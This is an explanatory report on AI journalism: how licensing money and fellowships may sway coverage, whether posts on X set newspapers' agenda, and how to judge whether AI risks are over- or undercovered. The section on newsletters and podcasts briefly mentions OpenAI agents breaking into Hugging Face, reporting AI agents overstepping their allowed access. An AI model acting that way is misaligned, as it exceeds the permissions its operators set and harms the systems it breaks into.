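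These interviews explain why a publisher might hesitate to offend an AI company, but they were about business relations and did not examine any news coverage. An executive can negotiate a contract that the AI reporter never sees, and the reporter may even write more critically to show independence. But an editor who knows the contract is due for renewal may ask for another round of checks on a damaging story, and nobody outside the newsroom would notice the delay.

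A publisher that refuses a deal isn't necessarily neutral either. *The New York Times* has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement since 2023, so it has a financial interest in showing that they misused its work. Readers can learn about either kind of interest from a disclosure, but not whether it changed the article.

### How to measure the effect of the money

The cases prove that all these routes exist but not how common they are, because each case became known through a disclosure, a complaint or a mistake, such as leaving the editing tools visible in a website's code. A more competent operation might never have been discovered. To estimate how common such ties are, researchers could take a random sample of AI articles and trace who paid each author and who had contracts with each publisher. They would still miss secret payments, so the result would be a minimum.

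Licensing deals offer the best chance of measuring an effect on content, because publishers signed them at different times. A research team could collect stories about OpenAI from before and after each deal, remove the names of the publications, and have raters judge how critical each story is. Stories from the same period by publishers without a deal would show how coverage was changing anyway.

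Suppose the share of critical stories falls from 40% to 30% at publishers that signed a deal, and from 40% to 35% at those that did not. Half of the ten-point fall would then have happened without a deal, so the deals might explain the other five points. The team could also check how the same publishers covered a lab that was not paying them. If that coverage became less critical by the same amount, the publishers had probably become friendlier to AI in general.

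This comparison would miss stories that a publisher decided not to run. To find those, the researchers would need to list events that every outlet could have covered, such as lawsuits and safety disclosures, without looking at the coverage first. If publishers with deals ignored more of the events that embarrassed OpenAI, but no more of those that embarrassed its rivals, that would be stronger evidence than a change in tone.

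Applicants who narrowly missed a place in the Tarbell fellowship would be a good comparison group for the fellows. They presumably resemble the fellows in skill and interest in AI, so later differences in what the two groups published would be evidence of the fellowship's effect. Comparing the fellows with other AI reporters in the same newsrooms would show whether Tarbell selects people with unusual views. Tarbell had only 16 fellows in 2025, so a study would need several years of data, and Tarbell would have to share its applicant records.

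No study of AI coverage seems to have made any of these comparisons. The *Washington Examiner*'s review comes closest to one for the fellows, and adding a comparison group would have required little more than reading stories by the other AI reporters at the same publications.

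## Whether social media sets the newsroom's agenda on AI

Posting on X (formerly Twitter) is free, while paying a reporter or buying a talk show is expensive. Many people who build AI systems post there, and many reporters who cover them read it, so it is plausible that posts on X determine which AI stories newspapers run. This would be a case of intermedia agenda-setting, which concerns how media influence each other's choice of stories rather than how readers react. Most of the careful evidence comes from political news, and the few measurements that cover AI end before ChatGPT's release.

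### How journalists judge a tweet

Shannon McGregor and Logan Molyneux tested whether journalists take news less seriously when they see it as a tweet. They randomly assigned 212 US journalists to see either tweets or headlines that looked as if they came from the Associated Press wire, and asked how newsworthy the items were. Because the assignment was random, a difference in ratings between the two groups would most likely be due to the format.

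Journalists who used Twitter heavily in their reporting rated the tweets and the wire headlines as equally newsworthy, while those who used it little rated the tweets lower. Light users may miss a real story because it broke on Twitter, and heavy users may give a stranger's post as much weight as a wire report, even though an editor has checked the report and possibly nobody has checked the post.

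However, the experiment randomised only the format. The journalists chose how much to use Twitter, so heavy users may also have differed in age, employer or subject, and the experiment cannot show that using the platform changed anyone's judgement. Journalists may also rate an item highly in a survey without being willing to spend a day reporting it. If most AI reporters are heavy users, as seems likely, they would initially give a researcher's post about a dangerous model roughly the same weight as a wire story, but the experiment did not test AI reporters separately.

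Tweets can also affect what journalists think the public believes. In *From the Streets to the Tweets*, Beckers and Strikovic (2026) ran a survey experiment with 143 political journalists in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They varied whether information about public opinion came from Twitter or from traditional methods such as polls, and whether it was an overall figure or individual quotations. The journalists considered polls more representative than Twitter, but a handful of citizens' tweets had the strongest influence on their estimates of public opinion, especially on lighter subjects.

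The journalists apparently knew which evidence was better but still gave more weight to the weaker evidence. Suppose an editor sees a poll in which 40% of people worry about AI taking their jobs, then reads five furious tweets about it. She may say she trusts the poll but come away thinking nearly everybody is furious. This could lead her to assign more stories about AI and employment, but Beckers and Strikovic measured estimates of public opinion, not story assignments.

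Reporters also put tweets directly into their articles. Molyneux and McGregor, in *Legitimating a Platform*, examined American news stories that contained tweets and argued that reporters treat them more as ready-made content than as statements from sources, which they would have to verify. A post by an AI lab's chief executive suits this practice because it has a date, a name and a quotable sentence. The reporter can use it without calling anyone, but loses the chance to ask a question.

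### How researchers test who leads

Experiments can show how journalists react to a tweet, but not how often tweets lead to news. For that, most researchers use time series. They count, for example, how many posts on X and how many newspaper articles mention AI each day, and then test whether one count helps to predict the other. A simple version of the test is:

articles today = a + b × (articles yesterday) + c × (posts yesterday) + error

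The term with *b* accounts for newspapers' tendency to keep covering a subject. The researchers look mainly at *c*, which measures whether yesterday's posts improve the prediction once yesterday's articles are taken into account. If *c* is 0.02, 500 extra posts on Monday predict ten extra articles on Tuesday. The researchers then swap the two counts to test whether articles predict later posts. If only the first test gives a clear result, they say that X leads. This is usually called a Granger causality test, after the economist Clive Granger, but it shows only that one series helps predict another.

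An outside event can easily produce the same result by prompting both posts and articles. Suppose an AI lab gives reporters documents under embargo on Monday and releases a model at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. Posts on X jump within minutes, while printed newspapers carry the story on Wednesday. The test will show that Tuesday's posts predicted Wednesday's articles, even if no reporter opened X. The newspapers came second only because they print overnight.

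The test can also miss real influence. If a reporter sees a post at noon and publishes an article at 2 p.m. on the same day, the previous day's posts won't predict the article. Researchers can count by the hour instead of by the day, but then many of the counts are zero, which makes the statistics unreliable.

### Which Twitter users matter

In *Inter-media agenda-setting in the social media age*, Harder, Sevenans and Van Aelst (2017) dealt with several of these problems in a study of the Belgian election campaign of May 2014. They collected items from five Flemish newspapers, three news websites, television, radio and Twitter, and kept the 9,935 that were politically relevant. Their Twitter sample was built around 1,317 accounts, more than half of which belonged to journalists or news organisations. They analysed the accounts of media, politicians and everyone else separately, whereas most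 earlier studies had treated Twitter as a single medium.

They divided each day into three six-hour blocks and measured how much of each platform's attention went to subjects such as immigration or health care. News websites, radio, and the Twitter accounts of journalists and news organisations led other media, while newspapers and television mostly followed. Other Twitter users, including citizens, experts and civil society groups, had no detectable effect on any traditional medium.

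Some of Twitter's apparent influence on newspapers may come from journalists who tweet about a subject before writing an article on it. A reporter can tweet a politician's remark at noon and write it up for the next day's paper, and a time series will show this as Twitter influencing the newspaper. The websites in the sample belonged to newspapers or to the public broadcaster and routinely shared their content, so they were not independent of the older media either.

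A broad subject such as immigration can also cover unrelated events, so in a second analysis Harder and colleagues grouped items about the same event and recorded which platform covered each event first. They found 414 stories that appeared on more than one platform.

| Platforms compared | First more often | Share of the stories that both covered |
|---|---|---|
| Media accounts on Twitter and news websites | News websites | 60% |
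| Politicians on Twitter and news websites | Politicians on Twitter | 55% |
| Politicians and media accounts on Twitter | Media accounts | 62% |
| Radio and newspapers | Radio | 53% |

Most of these margins are small, and no platform always led. When media accounts followed a news website, the median delay was 0.7 hours, probably because many of their tweets linked to the same article. Newspapers did better than in the first analysis, leading other platforms in 36% to 52% of cases despite publishing only once a day. The team could not tell which journalists had taken a story from which outlet. They also built their list of stories from traditional media, so it would omit any subject that was popular on Twitter but ignored by every newsroom.

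Influence can also run in both directions. In the first analysis, politicians' tweets and news websites' coverage each predicted the other. Radio and media accounts had the same two-way relationship. Yoo (2024) reports in *A Multivariate Time-Series Analysis of the Agenda-Setting Effects* that Jang, Park and Lee found a similar cycle between Twitter and traditional media during the 2014 ice bucket challenge.

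Yoo's own study examined news coverage and 397,665 tweets about US immigration around the 2016 presidential election, and separated influential Twitter users from ordinary ones. Before the election, only one agenda-setting effect was statistically significant. Afterwards, six of a possible nine were. Part of this increase may be due to the longer second period, which lasted 84 days compared with 39 for the first, because small effects are easier to detect in a longer series. The news media and the two groups of users can influence one another in only six ways, so the nine presumably include each group's effect on its own later activity.

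News media seem to have led social media on the same subject a few years later. *Second level agenda setting effects of news media* covers the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and finds that the press influenced which aspects of immigration people discussed on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Conservative outlets drew attention to travel, and liberal ones to the border and court rulings. The strongest evidence also suggests that the news leads, because King and colleagues chose publication dates at random and still saw Twitter discussion rise. No comparable experiment seems to have randomised what people post to see what newspapers then cover.

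It is hard to say which users in these studies most resemble AI researchers, since an employee of an AI lab is neither a journalist nor an ordinary citizen. Politicians may be the closest match, because they too are the subjects of news and announce things before reporters write about them. If so, researchers' posts may often precede articles without determining what newspapers as a whole cover. Elections are also unusually predictable. Harder and colleagues expected outsiders to have more influence during unexpected events, and a sudden resignation from an AI lab is less predictable than a campaign event.

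### AI in the French press and on social media

The largest comparison of AI coverage in newspapers and on social media comes from the French researchers whose newspaper data showed the rise in experts' warnings in 2015. They compared their 13,795 newspaper articles with 3,599,335 posts from X and 63,213 from Facebook. The articles and X posts run from January 2012 to June 2022, and the Facebook posts from November 2012 to November 2022. They searched for the French terms for "artificial intelligence" and "deep learning", and added the hashtag #AI on X.

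Software then cut the texts into short segments and grouped those that used similar combinations of words. A group might contain many segments with "facial", "recognition", "police" and "freedom". The researchers would read examples and interpret the group as one way of framing AI. They also checked which groups were unusually common in a given year. This method can find subjects that nobody thought to look for, but shared vocabulary is a crude measure of framing, because an article defending police use of facial recognition and one attacking it may contain nearly the same words.

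For the newspapers, the team also extracted the names of people and organisations that often appeared together. From 2016 to 2019, these names formed four main clusters:

- Large technology companies and their heads, such as Google, Apple, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg
- French and European politics, including Macron and the European Commission
- Carmakers such as Toyota and BMW
- Defence, aerospace and security companies, such as Airbus and Thales

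A small fifth cluster contained the left-wing newspaper *L'Humanité*, a trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee. The researchers concluded that industry and government "monopolise the discourse". This conclusion goes further than their data, because they counted names rather than sources. The map also included only names that appeared together more than 30 times, so it would leave out critics who each appear once.

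The choice of newspapers probably increased the share of companies too. Two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, supplied 6,905 of the articles, or half the total. A sample with so many business articles would be full of company names no matter where the reporters found their stories.

On X, the researchers grouped users who often retweeted one another. From 2016 to 2019, the largest group, with 37.5% of users, interacted with accounts posting technology and business news. Content creators and influencers attracted 7.9%, think tanks, intellectuals and conference speakers 7.5%, mainstream media 5.7% and government accounts 4.5%. From 2020 to 2022, the mainstream media group fell to 2.8%, while a group around think tanks, digital specialists and analysts reached 40.1%. Two political groups also appeared, one of far-right users and people spreading misinformation (4.4%) and a smaller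 one of technology critics and left-leaning users (1.7%).

The researchers identified each group by looking at its ten most retweeted accounts, so the labels describe those accounts better than the rest of the group. The media group was small, but newspapers could still have been influential, because people in both political groups shared articles from the media group and a single newspaper account can supply links to thousands of users.

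### Did French newspapers follow social media?

The French study compares what people discussed on each platform, but it does not test whether discussion on one predicts later discussion on another, so it cannot establish whether social media led newspapers or the reverse. The timing suggests instead that outside events moved both.

Press coverage peaked in 2018, when the president announced the government's AI strategy, and posts on X peaked too. X users turned suddenly to conferences, business uses of AI and ethics, which together made up about half of the posts from 2016 to 2019, while the press gave more space to national politics, economics and regulation. Newspapers didn't need X to learn of the president's announcement, and X users could have learned of it from the government or the news. Activity on X and Facebook also began to grow in 2015, when newspapers covered the open letter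 on autonomous weapons.

French newspapers became more critical of some uses of AI from about 2019, when Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival. Between 2020 and 2022, *Le Monde*, *Libération*, *La Croix* and *L'Humanité* shared a vocabulary of facial recognition, freedoms and regulation, while *Les Échos*, *La Tribune* and *Le Figaro* wrote more about innovation and economics. The Nice test and new laws seem to explain this split better than social media does.

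Facebook's AI content was the least like the press's. Apocalyptic scenarios made up 5.2% of it from 2016 to 2019. In the final period, cryptocurrencies and automated trading accounted for 18.1% and conspiracy theories for 9.4%, including a claim that "COVID-19" was a code for artificial intelligence. The researchers did not report similar themes in the newspapers. This suggests that French reporters took little of their AI agenda from Facebook, though they may have picked up individual stories there.

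### Tweets, Congress and *The New York Times*

The closest thing to a direct test of X's influence on AI coverage is in a study about politicians. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether public discussion of AI affects how much attention the US Congress pays to it. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019.

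Schiff first compared the weekly counts in pairs, using models that allow for trends over time. The table shows the change in one group's output associated with a rise of one standard deviation in the other's weekly output.

| Comparison | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| More public tweets, effect on Congress | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| More tweets by Congress, effect on the public | +2.4% | 0.002 |
| More *New York Times* articles, effect on Congress | +13.1% | 0.024 |
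| More tweets by Congress, effect on *The New York Times* | +8.5% | 0.010 |
| More public tweets, effect on *The New York Times* | +0.9% | 0.828 |
| More *New York Times* articles, effect on the public | −0.1% | 0.896 |

The models in the first two rows compare tweets from the same week, so they cannot show whether the public influenced Congress or Congress influenced the public, even though the percentage is far larger for the public's influence on Congress. In a simple regression, the correlation between two counts is the same in both directions, and the percentages differ because one count varies more relative to its average. Congress averaged fewer than seven AI tweets a week, so one or two extra made a large percentage difference, while the public averaged more than 31,000. Schiff's models are a little more complicated, but the nearly equal p-values suggest that the first two rows describe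 much the same association.

His second analysis is better evidence of who influenced whom, because it uses all three counts from the previous two weeks to predict the next week's counts. Public tweets still predicted attention in Congress, explaining about 9% to 10% of its variation, but attention in Congress did not predict public tweets. The effect appeared for AI in general and for tweets about innovation and the economy, but not for tweets about ethics or competition with China. People on Twitter who wanted Congress to pay more attention to AI's dangers therefore had no detectable success, at least in those years.

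The last two rows matter most for newsrooms. An unusually busy week on Twitter was associated with only 0.17 more articles in *The New York Times*, well within what chance would produce. For innovation alone, the figure was 1.18 articles, which was also not statistically significant. The newspaper's coverage had no detectable effect on public tweets either, which doesn't fit the idea that the news simply sets the agenda for social media.

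Individual tweets may still have influenced the newspaper. In a weekly total, a post by a leading researcher counts the same as any other, and a single important post could lead to ten articles without noticeably changing a total of 31,000. Schiff also acknowledges that people who tweet about AI are not typical of the public. Many users of #AI may have been promoting conferences or software, as in the French data. A researcher announcing that she has left an AI lab because she fears its models might not use the hashtag, so the count could miss her post.

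Studies of AI coverage have found that names from industry and government were prominent in the French media, and that the volume of #AI tweets did not move with the number of AI articles in one American newspaper. No published study appears to have measured whether posts by AI researchers lead newspapers to cover particular risks. Other research has found that journalists who use Twitter heavily judge a tweet much as they judge a wire headline, that media accounts matter more than ordinary users, and that influence can run both ways between social media and the press. These findings may well hold for AI, but that is still an inference, because they concern journalists in general or political and viral subjects.

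### Reporters who returned to X

Accounts from 2026 suggest that AI insiders now matter more on X than the older studies could show. In *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, Fischer and Mills (2026) describe X as a place where people in the field discuss new models, papers and departures, and sometimes break news before other media do. Executives who had rarely posted have joined in. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account in July 2026 with a post in favour of open AI models.

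The story of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic also began on X, where he announced it on 8 September in a thread that explained his safety concerns. Evan Hubinger replied with his estimate of the chance of human extinction. Fischer and Mills credit the two posts with starting a "ferocious news cycle" on the dangers of AI. After two days, Coxon's post had more than 100 million views, though that figure counts how often X displayed the post, not how many people read it.

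The posts were public and came before the coverage, which is good evidence that the story came from X but weaker evidence that newsrooms would not have covered it otherwise. Coxon could have given the same warning to a newspaper, and a researcher's resignation from a leading AI lab would probably still have been news. X may have affected how quickly newsrooms covered the story more than whether they did, since every newsroom saw the thread at once and none had to confirm another's exclusive.

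Journalists who avoided X because of Musk now have to weigh that decision against their work. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, quit X and announced a return three years later, in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (October 2026). Reece (2026), in *Watching X*, quotes Newton's complaint that people in AI product and policy work refuse to leave the platform, "no matter how bad it gets". Tinworth (2026), in *Cuttings*, agrees that AI reporters can hardly avoid it, and quotes the journalist Mathew Ingram, who pointed out that the heads of AI labs and some of their best-known critics post there at length.

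Newton had another reason to use X besides finding stories. In the passage that Reece quotes, he wrote about "attempting to influence the AI policy conversation" and expected the next year to be decisive for AI policy and safety. A reporter who only wanted to read people on X could do so without posting. Newton also discloses in the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so X is not his only connection with the people he covers.

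In *Casey Newton And John Gruber Slink Back To Elon Musk's Right-Wing Propaganda*, Bode (2026) rejects the claim that good AI reporting requires being on X, and suspects that Newton's real motive is a larger audience. He says that Bluesky, a smaller rival, often sends more readers to news stories than X does. Bode's tone is hostile and he can't know Newton's motives, but his first point is worth taking seriously, since Hilke Schellmann and Karen Hao, for example, found people inside AI companies through conferences, LinkedIn and private messages.

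Other journalists have stayed away from X. Tenbarge stopped posting there after the 2024 election and wrote in *I'm Still Glad I Quit Twitter* (November 2026) that she was even happier with the decision. She believes that X's algorithm, which she describes as right-leaning, has warped the thinking of some colleagues. If she is right, reporters who go there for AI news may also absorb its political slant, but her evidence is what she has seen among people she knows.

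These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have surveyed how many AI reporters have left X or come back. Siegler (2026), in *Twitter is Back. Shhh… Magic Dance!*, calls the comeback a matter of "vibes" and not really a surge in usage. Figures for all users don't settle the question either, because a few hundred well-informed accounts may be more useful to a reporter than millions of ordinary ones. Lagidze (2026), in *Bluesky lost half its active users*, cites an estimate that Bluesky's app fell from 22.1 million monthly users at the end of 2024 to 10.7 million in spring 2026. Fischer and Mills cite January 2026 data in which Threads, owned by Meta, had more daily mobile users than X, at 141.5 million against 125 million, but AI researchers had not moved to Threads.

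### Newsletters, podcasts and a conference

Reporters on AI also read newsletters, listen to podcasts and meet sources in person, and a study that compares only X with newspapers will miss these sources. Newton's column announcing his return to X was mainly about a proposal to limit how intelligent AI models can become. He had spent the previous weekend at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley where AI lab executives, officials and non-profit leaders meet a small number of journalists. He wrote that the questions there seemed more urgent than in earlier years, and named the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face as one reason. A researcher who saw the proposal spread on X after the column might credit X with a subject that Newton had picked up at the conference.

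Podcasts make it even harder to separate social media from the press. Newton and Kevin Roose presented *Hard Fork* for *The New York Times* from autumn 2022. Newton (2026) writes in *What was Hard Fork?* that they had expected to cover cryptocurrency, but OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after the show began. In September 2026, they announced a new podcast, *Machine Gods*, with the American public broadcaster NPR. Some other technology shows, including OpenAI's TBPN, broadcast live on X. If a lab's chief executive says something newsworthy on such a show, a viewer may post the clip and a newspaper may quote it. It is then hard to say whether the story came from a broadcast, a company or social media.

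Researchers could extend the lagged tests to newsletters and podcasts, since both have publication dates and many have transcripts. Data from X are now harder to get. The French team got its posts through Twitter's programme for academic researchers and a Meta tool called CrowdTangle. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, a few months after Musk bought the company and OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the data became expensive just as AI became a major news subject. Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024.

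Researchers could still study some of this using newspaper articles. They could collect several years of AI coverage and record which articles quote or link to a post on X, who wrote the post, and whether it appeared before the outlet's first article on the subject. This would miss reporters who got an idea from X without mentioning it, but it would separate posts by lab employees from those by other journalists, which a total for #AI cannot do.

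## Which AI risks get too much or too little coverage

Judging whether the press covers an AI risk too much or too little requires knowing how much coverage the risk gets and how much it deserves. Researchers have mostly studied the first question, sorting thousands of articles by the harms they mention. Their counts include only published articles about AI, so they don't show which stories editors rejected or how readers interpreted the ones that ran. There is no agreed standard for how much coverage a risk deserves, and the same risk can seem overcovered by one standard and undercovered by another.

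### Seven kinds of harm in six countries

For their six-country comparison, Allaham and colleagues downloaded 31,252 articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 20,935 that described an effect of AI on people or society, then to summarise every harm mentioned in them. GPT-4o found 36,793 harms in 12,385 of these articles.

GPT-4o also assigned each harm to one of the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers checked its work against 300 harms they had sorted by hand. The model's average F1 score was 0.90, where 1 means it found every case in a domain and added no wrong ones. Its lowest score was 0.76, on overreliance and loss of human agency.

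The table shows the percentage of each country's harm-reporting articles that mentioned each domain. An article can mention several domains, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Misuse (cyberattacks, weapons, disinformation, fraud) | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
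| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Socioeconomic harm ranked first in the United States and South Africa, and misuse ranked first in the other four countries. Overreliance ranked last in all six. The differences between countries were statistically significant for every domain except privacy and security.

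Some of these national differences may reflect differences between newspapers. *The Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli articles, and the *Daily Maverick* 148 of the 206 South African ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East could explain the attention to discrimination in South African and Israeli coverage. That is possible, but one editor's interests could produce the same figures. The significance tests also treat articles as independent, even though many come from the same newsroom.

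The American figures come from many more outlets, but 30% of the articles came from the business publications *Forbes*, *Fortune*, *Business Insider* and CNBC, which probably helped put economic harm at the top. The team could download only 17.5% of the articles on its list, because the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages. The sample is also entirely in English, which matters most for India and South Africa.

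### The same label for different stories

The team used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to sort the American outlets by political leaning. Articles in the right-wing group were more likely than those in the left-wing group to mention misuse (43.1% vs. 36.2%) and discrimination or toxic content (36.1% vs. 24.9%). They were less likely to mention socioeconomic or environmental harm (25.7% vs. 36.7%).

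However, the centre-right group had the highest figure for socioeconomic harm, 40.2%, and about four fifths of that group's articles came from *Forbes* and *Fortune*. Interest in economic harm therefore doesn't simply fall from left to right. The right-wing group was also small, and about three quarters of its articles came from *Hot Air*, *NewsBusters* and the *Daily Caller*.

Left-wing and right-wing outlets often covered different problems under the same category of harm. Right-wing stories about discrimination included complaints that Google's Gemini had depicted the Founding Fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT favoured the left. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a woman who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her because of a false facial recognition match. On system safety, left-wing outlets discussed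 ChatGPT's weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity. Allaham and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the contrast and did not count how often each type appeared.

The left and the right gave misinformation almost equal attention, at 21.6% and 20.8% respectively. If the percentages for discrimination had been similar, readers could have inferred very little from them about whether the two sides shared a concern.

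### Extinction and the environment

The seven domains are too broad to show how often the press writes about human extinction, because the system safety domain includes both runaway AI and ordinary software errors. An earlier study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used narrower categories for some risks. It covered the same months in 27 countries and found harms in 16,312 articles.

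Its categories came partly from government and company policies and partly from the articles themselves. Of the articles, 50.6% mentioned a societal risk, such as political deception or damage to the economy, and 32.9% mentioned a legal or rights-related risk. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%.

Economic risks alone appeared in 25.3% of the articles. The top domain in the six-country table is therefore probably mostly about jobs and money, with little about AI's energy and water use. A reader who saw only the domain's name could easily conclude that the environment was one of the press's main concerns.

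Existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% from left-wing ones. Environmental risks appeared in 0.7% of articles from right-wing outlets and 2.4% from left-wing ones. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of articles on existential risk, at 9.0%, and Africa had the lowest.

These percentages are less reliable than those from the six-country study. GPT-4o's average F1 score was only 0.60, so the team reported only the six of its 12 categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases that people had identified.

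### How to calculate overcoverage

None of these figures shows that a risk gets too much attention until someone chooses a benchmark. The coverage ratio makes the choice explicit:

coverage ratio = risk's share of coverage ÷ risk's share in the benchmark

If fraud makes up 20% of coverage and 10% of recorded incidents, its ratio of coverage to incidents is 2, so it gets twice the attention its share of incidents would justify. A ratio below 1 indicates undercoverage.

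One way to judge the coverage is to compare it with recorded incidents. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, report how the 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker on 10 June 2026 divide among the same seven domains. The tracker assigns each incident to one domain, so the incident shares add up to 100%. The article shares add up to about 152% because an article about both deepfake fraud and job losses, for example, counts in two domains.

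Dividing each domain's article count by the total for all seven domains, 18,795 mentions across the six countries, makes its share of coverage comparable with its share of incidents. Skipping this step can change whether a domain appears overcovered or undercovered. Discrimination appears in 20.1% of articles and accounts for 16.2% of incidents, a ratio of 1.24, which suggests overcoverage. But it makes up 13.3% of mentions, so the corrected ratio is 0.82, which suggests undercoverage.

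| Domain | Share of mentions | Share of incidents | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 23.8% | 1.6% | 14.9 |
| Misuse | 21.8% | 37.9% | 0.58 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 13.3% | 16.2% | 0.82 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 12.6% | 21.0% | 0.60 |
| Misinformation | 12.6% | 13.1% | 0.96 |
| Privacy and security | 9.8% | 7.5% | 1.32 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 6.1% | 2.8% | 2.18 |

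By this standard, misuse gets a little over half the coverage it should. Overreliance gets more than twice its share, even though it is the least covered domain in every country, and socioeconomic and environmental harm gets about 15 times its share.

A ratio of 15 is a reason to doubt the benchmark. It rests on only 24 incidents, and incident databases are poor at recording gradual harm. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database, which supplies the MIT tracker, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. A chatbot giving dangerous advice on a given day fits this definition well, but a slow fall in translators' pay has no date and perhaps no identifiable system, so it may never be recorded even if it hurts many people.

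The periods also differ, since the articles end in October 2024 and the tracker continues to June 2026. A rise in AI-assisted fraud after October 2024 would lower the ratio for misuse even if reporters had covered the risk in proportion at the time.

### What happens with experts as the benchmark

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks, which subdivide the same seven domains. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

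Each expert could choose the three risks that worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8% of experts), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities (21.6% each).

These five figures are enough to estimate how much priority the experts gave to misuse. If everyone made three choices, the percentages for all 24 risks add up to 300. Misuse consists of three risks: weapons and cyberattacks (counted as one), disinformation, and fraud. The first two add up to 48.9. Fraud was outside the top five, so it adds at most 21.6. Misuse received between 16.3% and 23.5% of all choices, which puts its coverage ratio between 0.93 and 1.34.

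The same calculation is much less precise for socioeconomic and environmental harm, because only one of that category's six risks made the top five. The category's share of the choices could be from 7.8% to 43.8%. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so someone could replace both ranges with exact shares.

The experts also rated how severe each risk was likely to be, but the five most severe risks scored almost the same, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. A crude alternative is to treat all 24 risks as equally important. Misuse, which includes three of the risks, then gets 12.5% of the priority, and socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes six, gets 25%.

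| Benchmark | Ratio for misuse | Ratio for socioeconomic and environmental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 0.58 | 14.9 |
| Experts' top three concerns | 0.93 to 1.34 | 0.54 to 3.0 |
| All 24 risks equally important | 1.74 | 0.95 |

The coverage is the same in every row, but the verdicts change. Misuse goes from clearly undercovered to covered about the right amount, and then to clearly overcovered. Socioeconomic harm goes from enormously overcovered to slightly undercovered.

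Any benchmark built from a list of risks also depends on how finely the list divides them, and equal weighting exposes this weakness. If the repository had split fraud into romance scams, voice cloning and fake invoices, misuse would have five risks out of 26 and would seem to deserve more coverage, even though the actual risks would be the same.

The panel has its own biases. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. The panel's two measures of importance also gave different results for overreliance, which ranked eighth among the top concerns but 20th for severity. The first ranking gives more support to the claim that the press neglects overreliance.

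### Incident databases built from news

Most records of AI incidents begin with a journalist, even though incidents seem more objective than opinions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the two best-known databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, as collections of public reports that come mainly from news and trade media. In March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident.

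Comparing news coverage with these databases is therefore partly a comparison of the news with itself. Suppose that AI causes 100 wrongful arrests and 100 wrongful refusals of welfare payments. Newspapers report 50 of the arrests and ten of the refusals, and a database records only those reported cases. Arrests then make up 83% of both the coverage and the database, so their coverage ratio is 1. Measured against all the cases that occurred, the ratio would be 1.67 for arrests and 0.33 for refusals. The comparison with the database doesn't show that refusals were under-reported, because the 90 unreported refusals are missing from the database too.

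This bias usually pulls ratios towards 1. When a ratio is still far from 1, the reason may be that some incidents generate hundreds of articles and others only one, or that articles discuss harms that the database doesn't count as incidents. The second reason probably explains the ratio of 14.9 for socioeconomic harm.

Incidents that had already made the news also helped determine which coverage Allaham and colleagues found, because the researchers took nine of their 40 search terms from articles linked to the AI Incident Database.

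Newer datasets have not solved the problem. *RiskNet* (2026) draws its incidents directly from the news. Weapons and cyberattacks make up 18.2% of them and fraud 11.8%, so misuse accounts for at least 30%, and its ratio would again be well below 1. This agrees with the MIT tracker, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both datasets depend on reporters. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges reporting bias as a limitation but still considers such incidents reasonable evidence of real harm. That seems fair for learning how systems fail, but less so for judging whether the press has missed something.

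Better benchmarks would come from records kept regardless of press interest, such as fraud complaints to the police, court filings, insurance claims or hospital reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) takes a partial step toward this by matching 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose in official filings. The filings do not depend on the press, but the incidents still come from incident records and articles, and companies have their own reasons for describing risks as they do. Public concern would be an even harder benchmark to interpret, because the coverage may have caused it.

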